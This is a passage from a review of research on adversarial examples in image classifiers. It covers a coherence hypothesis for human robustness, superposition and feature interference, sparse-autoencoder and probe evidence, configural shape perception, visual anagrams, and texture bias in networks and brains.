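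This repair creates a new weakness. Starting from an image with two features, an attacker could cover the places where five of the missing ones should be. Two of the five remaining places would already be filled, and the repaired rule would require four, so the attacker would have to add only two features, fewer than the lenient rule requires. The attacker would need something visible, such as a sticker, because a small perturbation can't cover half the object. People presumably avoid this mistake by also judging whether the covering object is plausible, which goes well beyond checking one concept's features.

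Line drawings show that which features are present matters more than how many. A drawing of a cat has no fur, colour or shading, yet people recognise it easily. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) tested recognition of objects whose outlines were broken into disconnected fragments. Fifty people remained highly accurate even when the outlines were very fragmented, while most of the more than a thousand models tested performed near chance. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) reports that the objects came from 12 everyday categories, such as bananas and shovels, and links the same human ability to cave paintings and cartoons. Silhouettes remove even the lines inside the object. ntv's *KI scheitert oft an simplen Silhouetten* (2026) describes a study in which more than 200 models had trouble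 with silhouettes, although people reliably recognise a cat from a rough one.

If the hypothesis is right, the features that must occur together are mainly pieces of shape, and people can recognise an object from their arrangement even when nearly everything else is missing. The hypothesis is therefore close to Wichmann and Geirhos's view that people recognise objects largely by shape. It would still add something to that view if people rejected a picture that had all the right pieces of outline in the wrong places.

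A sphinx has the body of a lion and the head of a human. The hypothesis correctly predicts that people will not call it simply a lion or a person, because it lacks half the features of each. But people confidently recognise a lion's body and a human head, and many also know the name for the combination. The hypothesis therefore has to apply to parts as well as whole objects, because the features within the head occur together, as do those within the body, even though such a head and body normally don't. An ordinary classifier has to divide its confidence among labels for whole objects, so it cannot report a lion's body with a human head.

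Medin and Schaffer use the example of a mannequin, which resembles a person in many ways but isn't judged to be one. They explain this by multiplying the similarities together, so that a near-zero similarity on one feature, such as being alive, can cancel all the others. But a mannequin is a poor example of missing coherence. Nearly all its visible features are present and in the right places, and in a photograph it could easily pass for a person. People reject it because of one important difference, and a rule can reject an object for one feature without checking how the rest fit together.

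The hypothesis works best on a fooling image that has the right texture but no object. In the "baseball" image of Nguyen and colleagues, people can see the red stitching and the white background, and can agree that baseballs have both, without seeing a baseball. Those features must therefore not be enough for them. But a real close-up of a ball might show little except stitching and leather, and people might still accept it as a baseball. For some concepts, such as chain mail or a honeycomb, a repeating texture is most of what there is to see. If coherence explains why people reject fooling images, they should accept more of them for these concepts than for concepts with many distinct parts. An experimenter could test that prediction by letting people answer "no object".

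### Unseen features, expectations and unusual images

Even if all four premises are true, people could resist most attacks because they cannot see the evidence for the target. Buckner mentions two possible reasons, lower acuity and an inability to grasp fine patterns spread over the whole image. An experimenter could separate this explanation from coherence by strengthening the features until people can see them. People should then accept the target if visibility was the only obstacle, but if coherence matters, they should accept it only when the features form a whole object.

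Menn and colleagues came close to this experiment. They increased the contrast of averaged perturbations, and people recognised the objects in them. But they argue that each network's perturbation contains only part of the information, and that averaging combines the parts as well as removing noise. People therefore saw an outline that was both visible and fairly complete, and both explanations predict that they would recognise it. Showing people perturbations from a single network would be more informative. For one type of attack, Menn and colleagues found that another network identified 5.5% of these, about the rate expected from guessing, and 56% of the averaged ones. They did not run that comparison with people. A cleaner test would remove the noise from a perturbation without filling in its missing parts.

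Expectation can also affect how much evidence people need before they accept a label. They need better evidence for a crocodile in a fruit bowl than for one in a river. Coherence, by contrast, concerns which combinations of features count as evidence. In a laboratory version of medical diagnosis, Hannah and Brooks (2006) asked people to judge how likely each new item was to belong to a suggested category, either the correct one or a plausible alternative, before classifying it. The suggestion substantially biased their final answers, even though the items were unambiguous, the rules were explicit and nobody was in a hurry.

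Fooling images probably produce the same effect. Nguyen and colleagues remark that once people know the label, they can often start to see why the network chose it. Showing people a list of labels in an experiment may therefore make the images look more convincing. To isolate the effect of coherence, an experimenter would have to vary how the features are arranged while keeping people's expectations the same, preferably by having people describe what they see before the target is named.

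Finally, people may notice that an image is strange and distrust it. The reviewers of the paper by Dujmović and colleagues suggested that people and networks may often categorise images in similar ways, but that nobody has yet built a network that recognises when an image is fooling it. In *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2024) similarly criticise conventional defences for lacking the reasoning to detect an illogical prediction.

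Adding a general alarm to a network is not easy. Nguyen and colleagues gave a digit classifier an extra class for fooling images and retrained it. The network learned to recognise the fooling images it had seen, but even after many rounds of retraining, the researchers could evolve new ones that fooled it. An alarm also cannot explain why people resist perturbations that they do not notice. And people can still label a line drawing, even though it looks unlike any photograph.

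Golan and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate how probable it was that each category was present in an image, so people could give every category a low rating. They compared these ratings with the predictions of several kinds of model. The models that predicted the ratings best had learned the distribution of images, not just a mapping from images to labels, although no model predicted the ratings fully. This fits the coherence hypothesis, because a model of how a cat's features vary together will assign a low probability to an image that has only some of them. However, a model of images in general also assigns low probabilities to strange images of any kind, so the result is also compatible with an alarm for strange images.

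A clear photograph of an unfamiliar animal would help to distinguish the two explanations. The picture looks natural, so it should not trigger an alarm for strange images. A person who had only that alarm and an additive readout would therefore name the familiar species that the animal most resembled. Someone who checks for coherence should accept "animal" but decline to name the species.

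## What adversarial images do to the features inside a network

According to the coherence hypothesis, an adversarial image supplies evidence for its false label but lacks the combination of features found in real examples of that label. Researchers can test this by recording every activation inside a network and comparing attacked images with ordinary ones. They have found that an attack can activate features in the same layer that rarely occur together, and that different layers can hold evidence for different objects.

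### How weak features add up to a false one

A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. ResNet-18, a small image classifier, computes scores for 1,000 classes from a layer of 512 numbers. If each class has its own direction in that layer, at most 512 of the directions can be at right angles to one another, so some must overlap. The overlap causes little interference as long as few features are active at once.

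Write vᵢ for the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1, and aᵢ for its activation. The layer's output h is the sum of every aᵢvᵢ. The network measures feature j by projecting h onto vⱼ, which gives the readout formula that Stevinson and colleagues use:

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j.

The first term is feature j's own activation. The rest is interference from every other active feature, which contributes its activation multiplied by its overlap with feature j.

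Suppose, for example, that a "crocodile" direction has an overlap of +0.1 with 100 other features and −0.1 with another 100. An ordinary photograph with no crocodile in it activates ten of these at strength 1, six with positive overlap and four with negative. The crocodile readout is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the network can learn to ignore anything below 0.5. An attacker now activates all 100 positively overlapping features at a strength of only 0.1. This adds

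100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1

to the readout, as much as a fully active crocodile feature would, although that feature's own activation is still zero. If the attacker had picked 100 of the 200 features at random, most of the contributions would have cancelled, typically leaving about 0.07.

Many small changes to features inside the network can add up to a large change in a readout, just as many small pixel changes can. An ordinary photograph is very unlikely to contain faint traces of a hundred unrelated things that all raise the same readout. An attack that produced this combination would therefore be incoherent in the sense the hypothesis requires.

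### Toy networks with known features

Stevinson and colleagues first studied networks simple enough for them to know every feature. The input is a list of numbers, mostly zeros, divided into k groups, one for each class. The correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. The network compresses the list into m numbers, usually fewer than k, and computes the class scores from those. After each attack, the researchers could add up the groups again and discard any case in which the correct class had changed, a check they could not make with photographs.

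For this network, the perturbation of a given L2 size that most raises the score of class t relative to class s is proportional to

Wₑᵀ(wₜ − wₛ),

where Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input, and wₜ and wₛ are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. The best attack therefore also changes the evidence for a third class if that class's direction overlaps with wₜ − wₛ. Stevinson and colleagues compared real PGD attacks with this formula using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random perturbations scored 0.

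Because the network is linear, the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores. PGD also follows a gradient, so this agreement is less impressive than it looks. Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, also warn that such a formula does not by itself show that superposition makes a network vulnerable.

Removing the superposition is a better test. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples, because any perturbation that changed the network's answer also changed the correct answer. Robust accuracy fell steeply as the number of classes per dimension rose.

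| Robust accuracy with | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The figures for one class per dimension fit poorly with the 1,000 failed attacks, unless this measure also counted attacks that changed the correct answer. In another test, the researchers kept one class's direction at right angles to all the others, and attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs. An independent replication found the same trends, although some of its robust accuracies differed by almost 20 percentage points.

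Experiments on the toy networks also suggest that attacks transfer between networks because their features are arranged similarly. Two networks have the same best attack if the angles between their features are the same, even if one arrangement is a rotated copy of the other. Stevinson and colleagues controlled the angles by changing which inputs tended to be active together during training. When the inputs were independent, networks that started from different random weights arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. Linking the inputs in pairs raised this to 33%. When a single pattern linked all the classes, the arrangements became nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred.

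Attacks may transfer poorly to people partly because the brain arranges its features differently from a network, since interference that adds up in one arrangement can cancel in another. But the experiment involved no people and provides no evidence about how the brain arranges its features.

### From toy networks to photographs

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which are image classifiers built on self-attention, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they measured how much each class's direction overlapped with the direction from the old label to the new one, and compared this with how much the perturbation raised or lowered that class's score. They left out the old and new labels, whose scores had to change for the attack to work. An attack that changed the label from "truck" to "car", for example, also raised the score for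 "ship" and lowered the score for "horse".

The correlation between the lists was 0.89 when the ten CIFAR-10 classes were squeezed into two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. The effect also appeared in an ordinary network without the narrow layer. Strong weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, reduced that network's activity from 29 dimensions to about 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

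Overlap between classes thus predicts an attack's side effects when a layer has few dimensions, but it is much worse at predicting whether the attack will succeed. As the narrow layer widened from two dimensions to ten, the average overlap between CIFAR-10 classes fell from 0.61 to 0.12, yet accuracy under attack, at an L∞ budget of 2/255, rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Over the same range, accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded photographs rose from 50% to 77%. Stevinson and colleagues use this contrast to argue that a narrow layer does not simply make a network worse at everything. But the small gain under attack also suggests that most of the vulnerability came from something other than overlap between the class directions, possibly from overlap in earlier layers, which the experiment did not measure.

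They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. They expect it to matter most in networks with little spare capacity and think it may be secondary in others.

### Whether superposition is the main cause

The idea that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which found that, as superposition formed, small networks became more than three times as vulnerable. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples.

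Gorton and Lewis trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct all 100. Rare features encourage superposition because they seldom appear together and interfere with each other. Gorton and Lewis varied how often features appeared to produce networks with different amounts of superposition. Vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension, but it dipped at the point where the features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions.

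Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse effect and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. Ordinary networks had about twice the average interference of the robust ones. This would explain why adversarial training reduces accuracy, since a network with less superposition can represent fewer features. However, the robust networks often resisted attacks better than expected from their amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are more vulnerable than others.

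An example from Stevinson and colleagues shows that two networks can both hold three classes in two dimensions but require different attacks, because the classes are arranged differently. In both networks, classes 1 and 2 have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so an attack from class 1 to class 2 moves along (−1, 1). If class 3 points along (1, 1)/√2, its overlap with this movement is 0 and the attack doesn't affect it. If class 3 points along (1, −1)/√2, the overlap is −√2 and the attack strongly suppresses it.

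The strongest evidence against superposition as a general explanation comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it. Measuring features per dimension from the weights won't do outside toy networks, because doubling every weight quadruples the result. Bereska and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They computed each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation and defined the number of effective features as

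F = e^H, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Four equally active features count as four, while two features with shares of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. The amount of superposition is this count, F, divided by the number of neurons.

Adversarial training increased the number of effective features (F) and made the networks more robust on simple tasks with ample capacity, but it reduced F on harder tasks or in smaller networks. This contradicts the claim that more superposition always means more vulnerability. It does not rule out that certain overlaps are harmful, because F does not measure the angles between features. Also, as long as F is smaller than the number of neurons, a network can gain effective features without the features having to interfere with each other.

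Critics have raised two further objections to the superposition account. First, toy networks that had to learn more features may have been more vulnerable because an attacker had more features to exploit, not because the features overlapped. Second, Huang and colleagues found in 2022 that deep, narrow networks tend to be more robust than shallow, wide ones, even though narrow layers might be expected to force features closer together. Defenders reply that the two kinds of network should have similar amounts of superposition if they have the same number of neurons and learn the same features. Nobody has tested whether the narrow networks have more superposition, as the second objection assumes. The first objection is harder to dismiss, although adversarial training changed both superposition and vulnerability in the toy networks even when the data stayed the same.

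### More active features in attacked images

Gorton and Lewis could not directly change the amount of superposition in a full-sized classifier, so their evidence from ResNet-18 is indirect. They trained sparse autoencoders on versions of the network with different amounts of adversarial training. For a given number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other cause, but a robust network's activity might instead be less varied and so easier to reconstruct.

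A second measurement, more directly relevant to coherence, was the average number of autoencoder features active for clean and attacked images, across 100,000 images of each kind.

| Part of ResNet-18 | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

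In the last stage, a PGD image activated 2.8 times as many features as a clean one. This is roughly what we would expect if an attack produces a false "crocodile" classification by combining many weak activations. But FGSM, which also fools ordinary networks, hardly changed the count in that stage. The count also doesn't show which features were active or whether their combination was unusual.

The autoencoder might also need many features to approximate any activity unlike the activity it was trained on. A comparison with random noise of the same size would have helped to rule this out. In a preliminary test on a larger vision transformer, Stevinson and colleagues replaced a layer's activity with an autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and the network still misclassified between 89% and 99% of the attacked images. This is somewhat reassuring, because it means the autoencoder's features captured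 most of what made those attacks work.

### When layers disagree

An attack could also make one object dominate the early layers and another the final answer. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) looked for this in ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, after training it further on CIFAR-10. For each layer, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from that layer's activity alone. They then attacked the full network 128 times with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

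The probes lost little accuracy except in the very last layers, and the probability of the attacker's target rose only in those layers. When the network's final answer for a picture of a dog was "car", most of its layers still contained good evidence of a dog. In their AlexNet study, Zhang and colleagues also found the reversal only in the last layer.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attacked the probes. An attack on one probe reduced its accuracy to zero but had little effect on probes at distant layers. The layers fell into roughly three groups, early, middle and late, and attacks on one group did not generally fool the others. Early and middle layers can therefore be fooled too, but they withstand the usual attack largely because it targets the final answer, and a perturbation designed for one readout transfers poorly to another, even within the same network. Disagreement between layers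 is still a useful warning sign, and some defences use it.

The small linear-probe study in which a lemon was misclassified as a tomato found a similar pattern for simpler concepts. In the last layer of a vision transformer, a signal for a sphere appeared as the oval signal faded, but the sphere signal did not change in the first and middle layers. The signal for yellow remained after an attack from "lemon" to "banana", as expected if the attack changes only what distinguishes the two fruits.

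The researchers called their claims early-stage and were not fully confident that the probes measured the intended concepts. They suspected that the late appearance of "sphere" might be an artefact of how they had labelled the images. With only 36 kinds of fruit and vegetables, a probe for spheres might partly be a probe for tomatoes, and its response would then just reflect the change of label.

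### Attacks that imitate a natural pattern

Under attack, a network's late layers can respond in a way that fits the wrong label quite well. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, matched individual units in ResNet-152 to concepts by comparing the image regions where each unit responded most with regions people had labelled. When an attack changed the label from "table lamp" to "studio couch", units for lamps in the last stage responded less and units for sofas responded more. When an attack changed "airliner" to "seashore", a response to beaches replaced the one to aeroplanes, while an early unit for blue, a colour that suits both sky and sea, kept responding.

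These are only two illustrations, but Xu and colleagues also ranked units by how much attacks altered them. In most of their tests, the units that changed most matched human concepts better than randomly chosen units did. An attack on the final answer evidently works partly through features that people can name. By the last layers, its effect can resemble replacing one object with another.

An attacker can also aim directly for a natural combination of features. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a method by Sabour and colleagues that needs no target label. The attacker chooses a photograph of a different object and one of the network's inner layers, then perturbs the original image, within an L∞ limit, until that layer's activity resembles its activity for the chosen photograph. When Sabour and colleagues converted the perturbed images' activity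 back into pictures, the results looked like the chosen photographs, so a perturbed image produces much the same combination of features at the attacked layer as a real example does.

This rules out the claim that adversarial images always activate unnatural combinations of features, but a weaker version is still plausible. Attacks on the network's final answer often leave early and late layers inconsistent with each other, and some activate far more features than ordinary images do. The evidence for this inconsistency is better than for unnatural combinations within a single layer, where it is clear only in toy networks.

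### Interference that nobody can see

Even the weaker claim is about the network's features, which may not correspond to anything a person could see. The hundred weak activations in the crocodile example might be responses to faint, nameless textures, so a viewer would see nothing incoherent in the image. People might then resist the attack only because the features in human vision overlap differently, and not because they check whether features occur together.

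Superposition also makes it harder to protect a network by adding a coherence check, because the check would have to rely on the network's own readouts, which interference can falsify. If the check required eight features, as the stricter rule in the ten-feature example does, an attacker could try to fake all eight, and Sabour and colleagues showed that an attack can imitate the activity of a whole layer. The check would make the network more robust only if faking many features at once took a noticeably larger perturbation than faking one.

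## How much people and classifiers rely on the arrangement of parts

In the study *Configural and featural processing in humans with congenital prosopagnosia*, the experimenters cut the eyes, nose and mouth out of photographs of faces and pasted them back in unnatural positions. They blurred other copies of the same faces, which removed the detail of the features but kept their arrangement. Psychologists call perception holistic, or configural, when it depends on how the parts are arranged and not just on which parts are there.

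The coherence hypothesis depends on people perceiving objects such as bananas and crocodiles in much the same way as faces, which many psychologists regard as a special case. Its third premise is that people respond to the joint pattern of features, and its fourth is that classifiers mostly sum the evidence. An experimenter can test both premises with the same pictures by rearranging an object's parts without altering them.

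### Silhouettes put back together wrongly

In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, Baker and Elder (2022) cut silhouettes in half along a horizontal line, flipped the bottom half and rejoined the halves. The resulting "Frankenstein" keeps nearly all the local pieces of the outline, but the halves no longer form the original shape. Baker's (2022) dataset, *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape Perception*, also covers whole and fragmented silhouettes.

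Frankensteins, which are objects with their parts put back together in the wrong places, confuse people but not convolutional networks, according to EEDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don't Match Human Visual Processing*. York University, where Elder works, says that changes meant to make the networks more like the brain did not make them sensitive to how the parts are arranged.

Baker, Lu and colleagues had earlier found much the same in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018). The networks they tested classified silhouettes much worse than people did, but better than they classified pictures of glass objects, which have confusing lines inside the outline. Rearranging the parts of a silhouette hardly affected the networks, but making its edges jagged while keeping the overall shape ruined their performance. The researchers concluded that networks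 use local relations between edges but do not represent the whole shape.

The third and fourth premises predict these results. If people were confused by an odd bit of outline at the join in a Frankenstein, the networks' performance should have dropped more than people's did, because the networks are so sensitive to edges. Doshi and colleagues object that flipping half of a symmetrical silhouette changes nothing, so the method understates the effect of arrangement for some shapes.

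The opposite experiment keeps the arrangement and removes most of the parts. Lonnqvist and colleagues found that people can still name half of the objects when only 35% of the outline fragments remain. Herzog and colleagues report human accuracy between about 20% and 80%, depending on the degree of fragmentation. Most networks did little better than the roughly 8% expected from guessing among twelve categories. People did better when the fragments were short lines than when they were dots, so they use the direction of each piece as well as its position.

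### Classifiers that add up small patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) describe their classifier, BagNet, which computes class scores separately for each small patch of an image, averages them over all the patches and chooses the class with the highest average. Because an average doesn't depend on order, BagNet cannot use the patches' positions. Its three versions have patches 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide, and the largest patch covers only about 2% of a 224-by-224 image. Doshi and colleagues report that these versions correctly classify 41%, 55% and 61% of ImageNet photographs, with 1,000 labels to choose from.

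Photographs therefore contain enough local evidence for a network to name most objects without knowing where anything is. Training does little to make a network learn the arrangement of parts, just as the natural images in the ten-feature example did not determine which rule a model learns. BagNet does not show that ordinary networks work this way, though, because their design allows them to use the positions of parts.

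*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2019) tested ordinary networks with pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People chose the shape about 95% of the time, while a network such as ResNet-50 chose the texture on 70% to 80% of trials. Some newer networks choose the shape nearly as often as people do.

A higher score does not necessarily mean that a network recognises shapes better. The usual measure, shape bias, is the fraction of answers that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. Suppose a network names the shape in 20% of the pictures, the texture in 60% and something else in the rest. Its shape bias is 20/80, or 25%. If a change to its training makes it name the texture in only 10% of the pictures, its shape bias rises to 20/30, or 67%, even though it still names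 the shape in 20% of them.

Doshi and colleagues found signs of this problem in real networks. When they removed the conflicting texture from the background but left the object alone, shape bias rose across 86 networks, even though the networks had not changed. The rise was about as large as the rise from training a network on pictures with altered textures. Shape bias is also a weak measure of reliance on arrangement, because a person who answers "cat" may be going by the ears, the whole outline or both, and the picture keeps both intact.

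Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, looked for texture bias without constructing such odd pictures. They showed networks synthetic images of plain textures, and the networks classified more than 25,000 of them as objects with over 96% confidence. These are in effect fooling images, although they were not evolved to fool a network. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, accuracy differed by up to 66% between images with the texture a network most associates with their class and images with other textures.

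Their best-known claim is that over 90% of "natural adversarial examples", which are difficult but unperturbed photographs, contain textures that do not match the correct label. This figure is weaker than it sounds because they identified the texture in a photograph by comparing the network's output for it with the network's outputs for textures. If a network misclassifies a photograph as a honeycomb, this method will tend to find a honeycomb-like texture in it, whatever caused the mistake. When ten graduate students chose from four textures for each photograph, their choices matched the method's results 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For pictures of coiled snakes, the students chose "swirly", while the method's result was "flecked".

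### The same pieces in two arrangements

A visual anagram tests arrangement more directly, because the same pieces make two different pictures. Doshi and colleagues used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form, for example, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. At each step, the program calculated one change to make the first arrangement more like a wolf and another to make the second more like an elephant, then combined them. The test has 72 pairs drawn from nine kinds of animal.

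A pair counts as correct only if the network identifies both animals correctly. Random guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 81. A classifier that evaluated each of the 16 pieces separately and added up the evidence would get the same total for both pictures, so it would give them the same label and score zero.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Anagram pairs with both animals correct |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 41% | 3% |
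| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 55% | 1% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 61% | 6% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16), trained on labels | 76% | 24% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16), trained on images with captions (SigLIP) | 75% | 78% |
| Vision transformer trained without labels (DINOv2-B/14) | 84% | 61% |

BagNet can score above zero because some of its patches straddle the borders between pieces, and the borders differ between the two pictures. Its low scores show that these patches help little. ResNet-50, which many of the attack experiments used, got 17% of the pairs. The best of the 86 models came close to people's scores. People saw each picture for 750 milliseconds before a patch of noise replaced it, then chose among the nine animals.

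The fourth premise therefore describes many older networks fairly well, but not the best recent ones. In these recent networks, a piece's effect on the answer depends heavily on where it is and what surrounds it, which contradicts the premise. High accuracy on photographs is not enough to produce this dependence. The two ViT-B/16 models in the table have nearly the same accuracy, but one gets more than three times as many pairs right.

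Some of that difference may have other causes. The anagrams look like paintings in black on a grey background, and a model trained on captioned pictures from many sources may be better at recognising paintings. The models also gave their answers in different ways. SigLIP matched each picture against the category names, while most of the others chose among ImageNet's 1,000 labels, which the researchers then grouped into nine animals. A useful control would be to measure each model's accuracy on pictures in the same style that are not anagrams.

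In a vision transformer, self-attention passes information between small patches of the image. Doshi and colleagues restricted which patches could share information in DINOv2, one layer at a time. When each patch could draw only on patches one or two steps away, the anagram score fell sharply, especially when they restricted the middle layers. The score hardly changed when each patch could draw only on patches farther away than that. The ViT-B/16 trained on labels depended much less on distant patches.

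In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, a high-scoring model, pictures of a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces produced more similar activity than pictures of two wolves made from different pieces. In the later layers, the two wolves produced more similar activity, and by the end it made no difference whether two pictures shared their pieces. In ResNet-50, pictures made from the same pieces continued to produce the most similar activity through the last layer.

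A follow-up presented in May 2026, *When Models See Wholes*, suggests how high-scoring models use the arrangement of parts. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) separated the part of a network's activity that records where a patch is from the part that records what it shows. In high-scoring models, the position record stays intact into the deeper layers, while the content record increasingly reflects the patch's surroundings. A patch of grey skin could then count as part of a trunk or part of a leg, depending on the rest of the picture.

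The anagrams test whether people use arrangement to tell animals apart, but not whether they notice when an animal's parts are in the wrong places. Each picture shows a complete animal, and neither people nor models could answer that there was no animal. A model could use arrangement to decide between a wolf and an elephant and still accept a heap of elephant parts as an elephant. The Frankensteins come closer to testing whether people reject a wrong arrangement, but an experiment that let people and newer models answer "neither" would be a better test.

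### Texture-like responses in the visual cortex

In *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022) showed people a natural picture of an object among synthetic pictures with similar complex features in scrambled positions. People easily picked out the natural one. The researchers could not identify it from brain-scanner recordings of areas that respond selectively to certain categories, even though people's sensitivity to arrangement might suggest that these areas respond differently when an object's parts are scrambled. They also could not identify it from the activity of networks trained on ImageNet.

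The recordings could predict how people sorted images into categories, so they were not simply too noisy. They also contained some information about arrangement. Weighting the responses in a way tailored to each image better distinguished natural arrangements from scrambled ones. This shows that a later stage of the brain could recover the arrangement this way, but not that it does. Jagadeesh's dissertation, *Texture and object representation for human visual perception* (2022), proposes that the visual cortex supplies a large set of features, and that attention and task demands select and combine them.

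Recordings from monkeys support the same conclusion. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* describes how the inferior temporal cortex responded to objects whose shape, texture and pose the experimenters varied independently. The responses carried information about both shape and texture, but more about texture. The experimenters then used the responses to decide which of two images matched a third, when one had the same shape as the third and the other had the same texture. The resulting choices favoured texture about as strongly as networks did.

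For *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures* (2024), Loke, Soerensen and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 57 people who saw a new image every fifth of a second. They tried to predict this activity from five kinds of network. Features the networks extracted from a texture version of each image, in which nobody could recognise an object, predicted people's responses to the original almost as well as features extracted from the original. This is better evidence of what networks and brains have in common than of what brains can do, because the method would miss any way the brain responds to arrangement that these networks don't share.

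*Face preference in early visual cortex is driven by image statistics* provides some evidence on the other side. It found that the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, showed no significant preference for scrambled face textures over scrambled object textures. The region's usual preference for faces must therefore depend on something that the scrambling destroyed. That could be the arrangement of the eyes, nose and mouth, but it could also be those features themselves, because the scrambling made the images unrecognisable. Jagadeesh and Gardner's method is better at telling these explanations apart because it controls the complexity of the features separately from their arrangement.

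Texture-like responses in these areas don't rule out the hypothesis, because it is about what people accept, and a later stage could check the arrangement of parts. But brains and older networks would then differ less in their features than in how they read those features out. This would fit Guo and colleagues' suggestion that a later stage may correct the errors that perturbations cause in the inferior temporal cortex.

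A checking stage that depends on attention should take time, so people should be easier to fool when they see an image only briefly. Elsayed and colleagues found a bias in quick answers but not in the slowest ones, which fits this prediction. However, Veerabadran and colleagues found extra errors even without a time limit, which does not fit. A more direct test would be to repeat the scrambled-object task with very short exposures. If people's accuracy fell to the level obtained from the recordings, that would support a late check.

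### Arrangement and robust accuracy

If people resist adversarial images because they check the arrangement of features, networks that respond more to arrangement should be harder to fool. The anagram study provides only indirect evidence on this, because Doshi and colleagues did not measure robust accuracy across their 86 models.

The networks tested included some with different amounts of adversarial training. As the training budget increased, shape bias rose, but the anagram score stayed the same. Since adversarial training raises robust accuracy, a network can evidently become much more robust without becoming more sensitive to arrangement. This counts against any claim that robustness requires such sensitivity. Sensitivity to arrangement could still explain part of the remaining gap in robustness between these networks and people.

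In the study, models with higher anagram scores kept more of their accuracy when the researchers added random noise to photographs. The correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. The anagram score also predicted how well models ignored backgrounds (0.76) and how they responded to noise in particular spatial-frequency bands (0.83). But resistance to random noise does not reliably predict resistance to attacks, as the earliest experiments on adversarial examples showed. The high-scoring models also differ from the others in their training data and methods, which could improve both their anagram scores and their tolerance of noise.

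Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) provide similar evidence in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans*. They sorted blurred, faded and otherwise distorted photographs by how difficult people find the distortions, then compared the mistakes that people and models made on them. Models trained on images and text together, a family that includes SigLIP, made the most consistently human-like mistakes, but no model agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with one another. The study did not test adversarial attacks or the arrangement of parts.

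Models that combine images and text can also be attacked, so the hypothesis should be tested by measuring whether fooling them takes a larger perturbation than fooling an otherwise similar model. The two ViT-B/16 models would be a good first comparison because they share a design and have almost the same accuracy but very different anagram scores. An experimenter could run the same white-box attack on both and record the smallest perturbation budget at which it succeeds on each.

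It would be evidence against the hypothesis if the model with the higher anagram score resisted adversarial examples no better than the other. If it did resist them better, its training data might still be the reason. To rule that out, the experimenter could train two copies of one network on the same photographs, adding anagrams to one copy's training and other pictures in the same painted style to the other's. The copies would then differ only in whether they had to learn the arrangement of parts.

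## How much of image space a concept occupies

A classifier that requires an object's parts to be in the right places accepts fewer images than one that only adds up the evidence for them. Geometric explanations of adversarial examples start from how many images a class contains and where they lie. Each possible image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, so a 32 by 32 colour picture is a point in 3,072 dimensions. A class is the set of points that a classifier gives the same label. If that set spreads through the whole space, every photograph will be close to some point in it.

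### A border near most images

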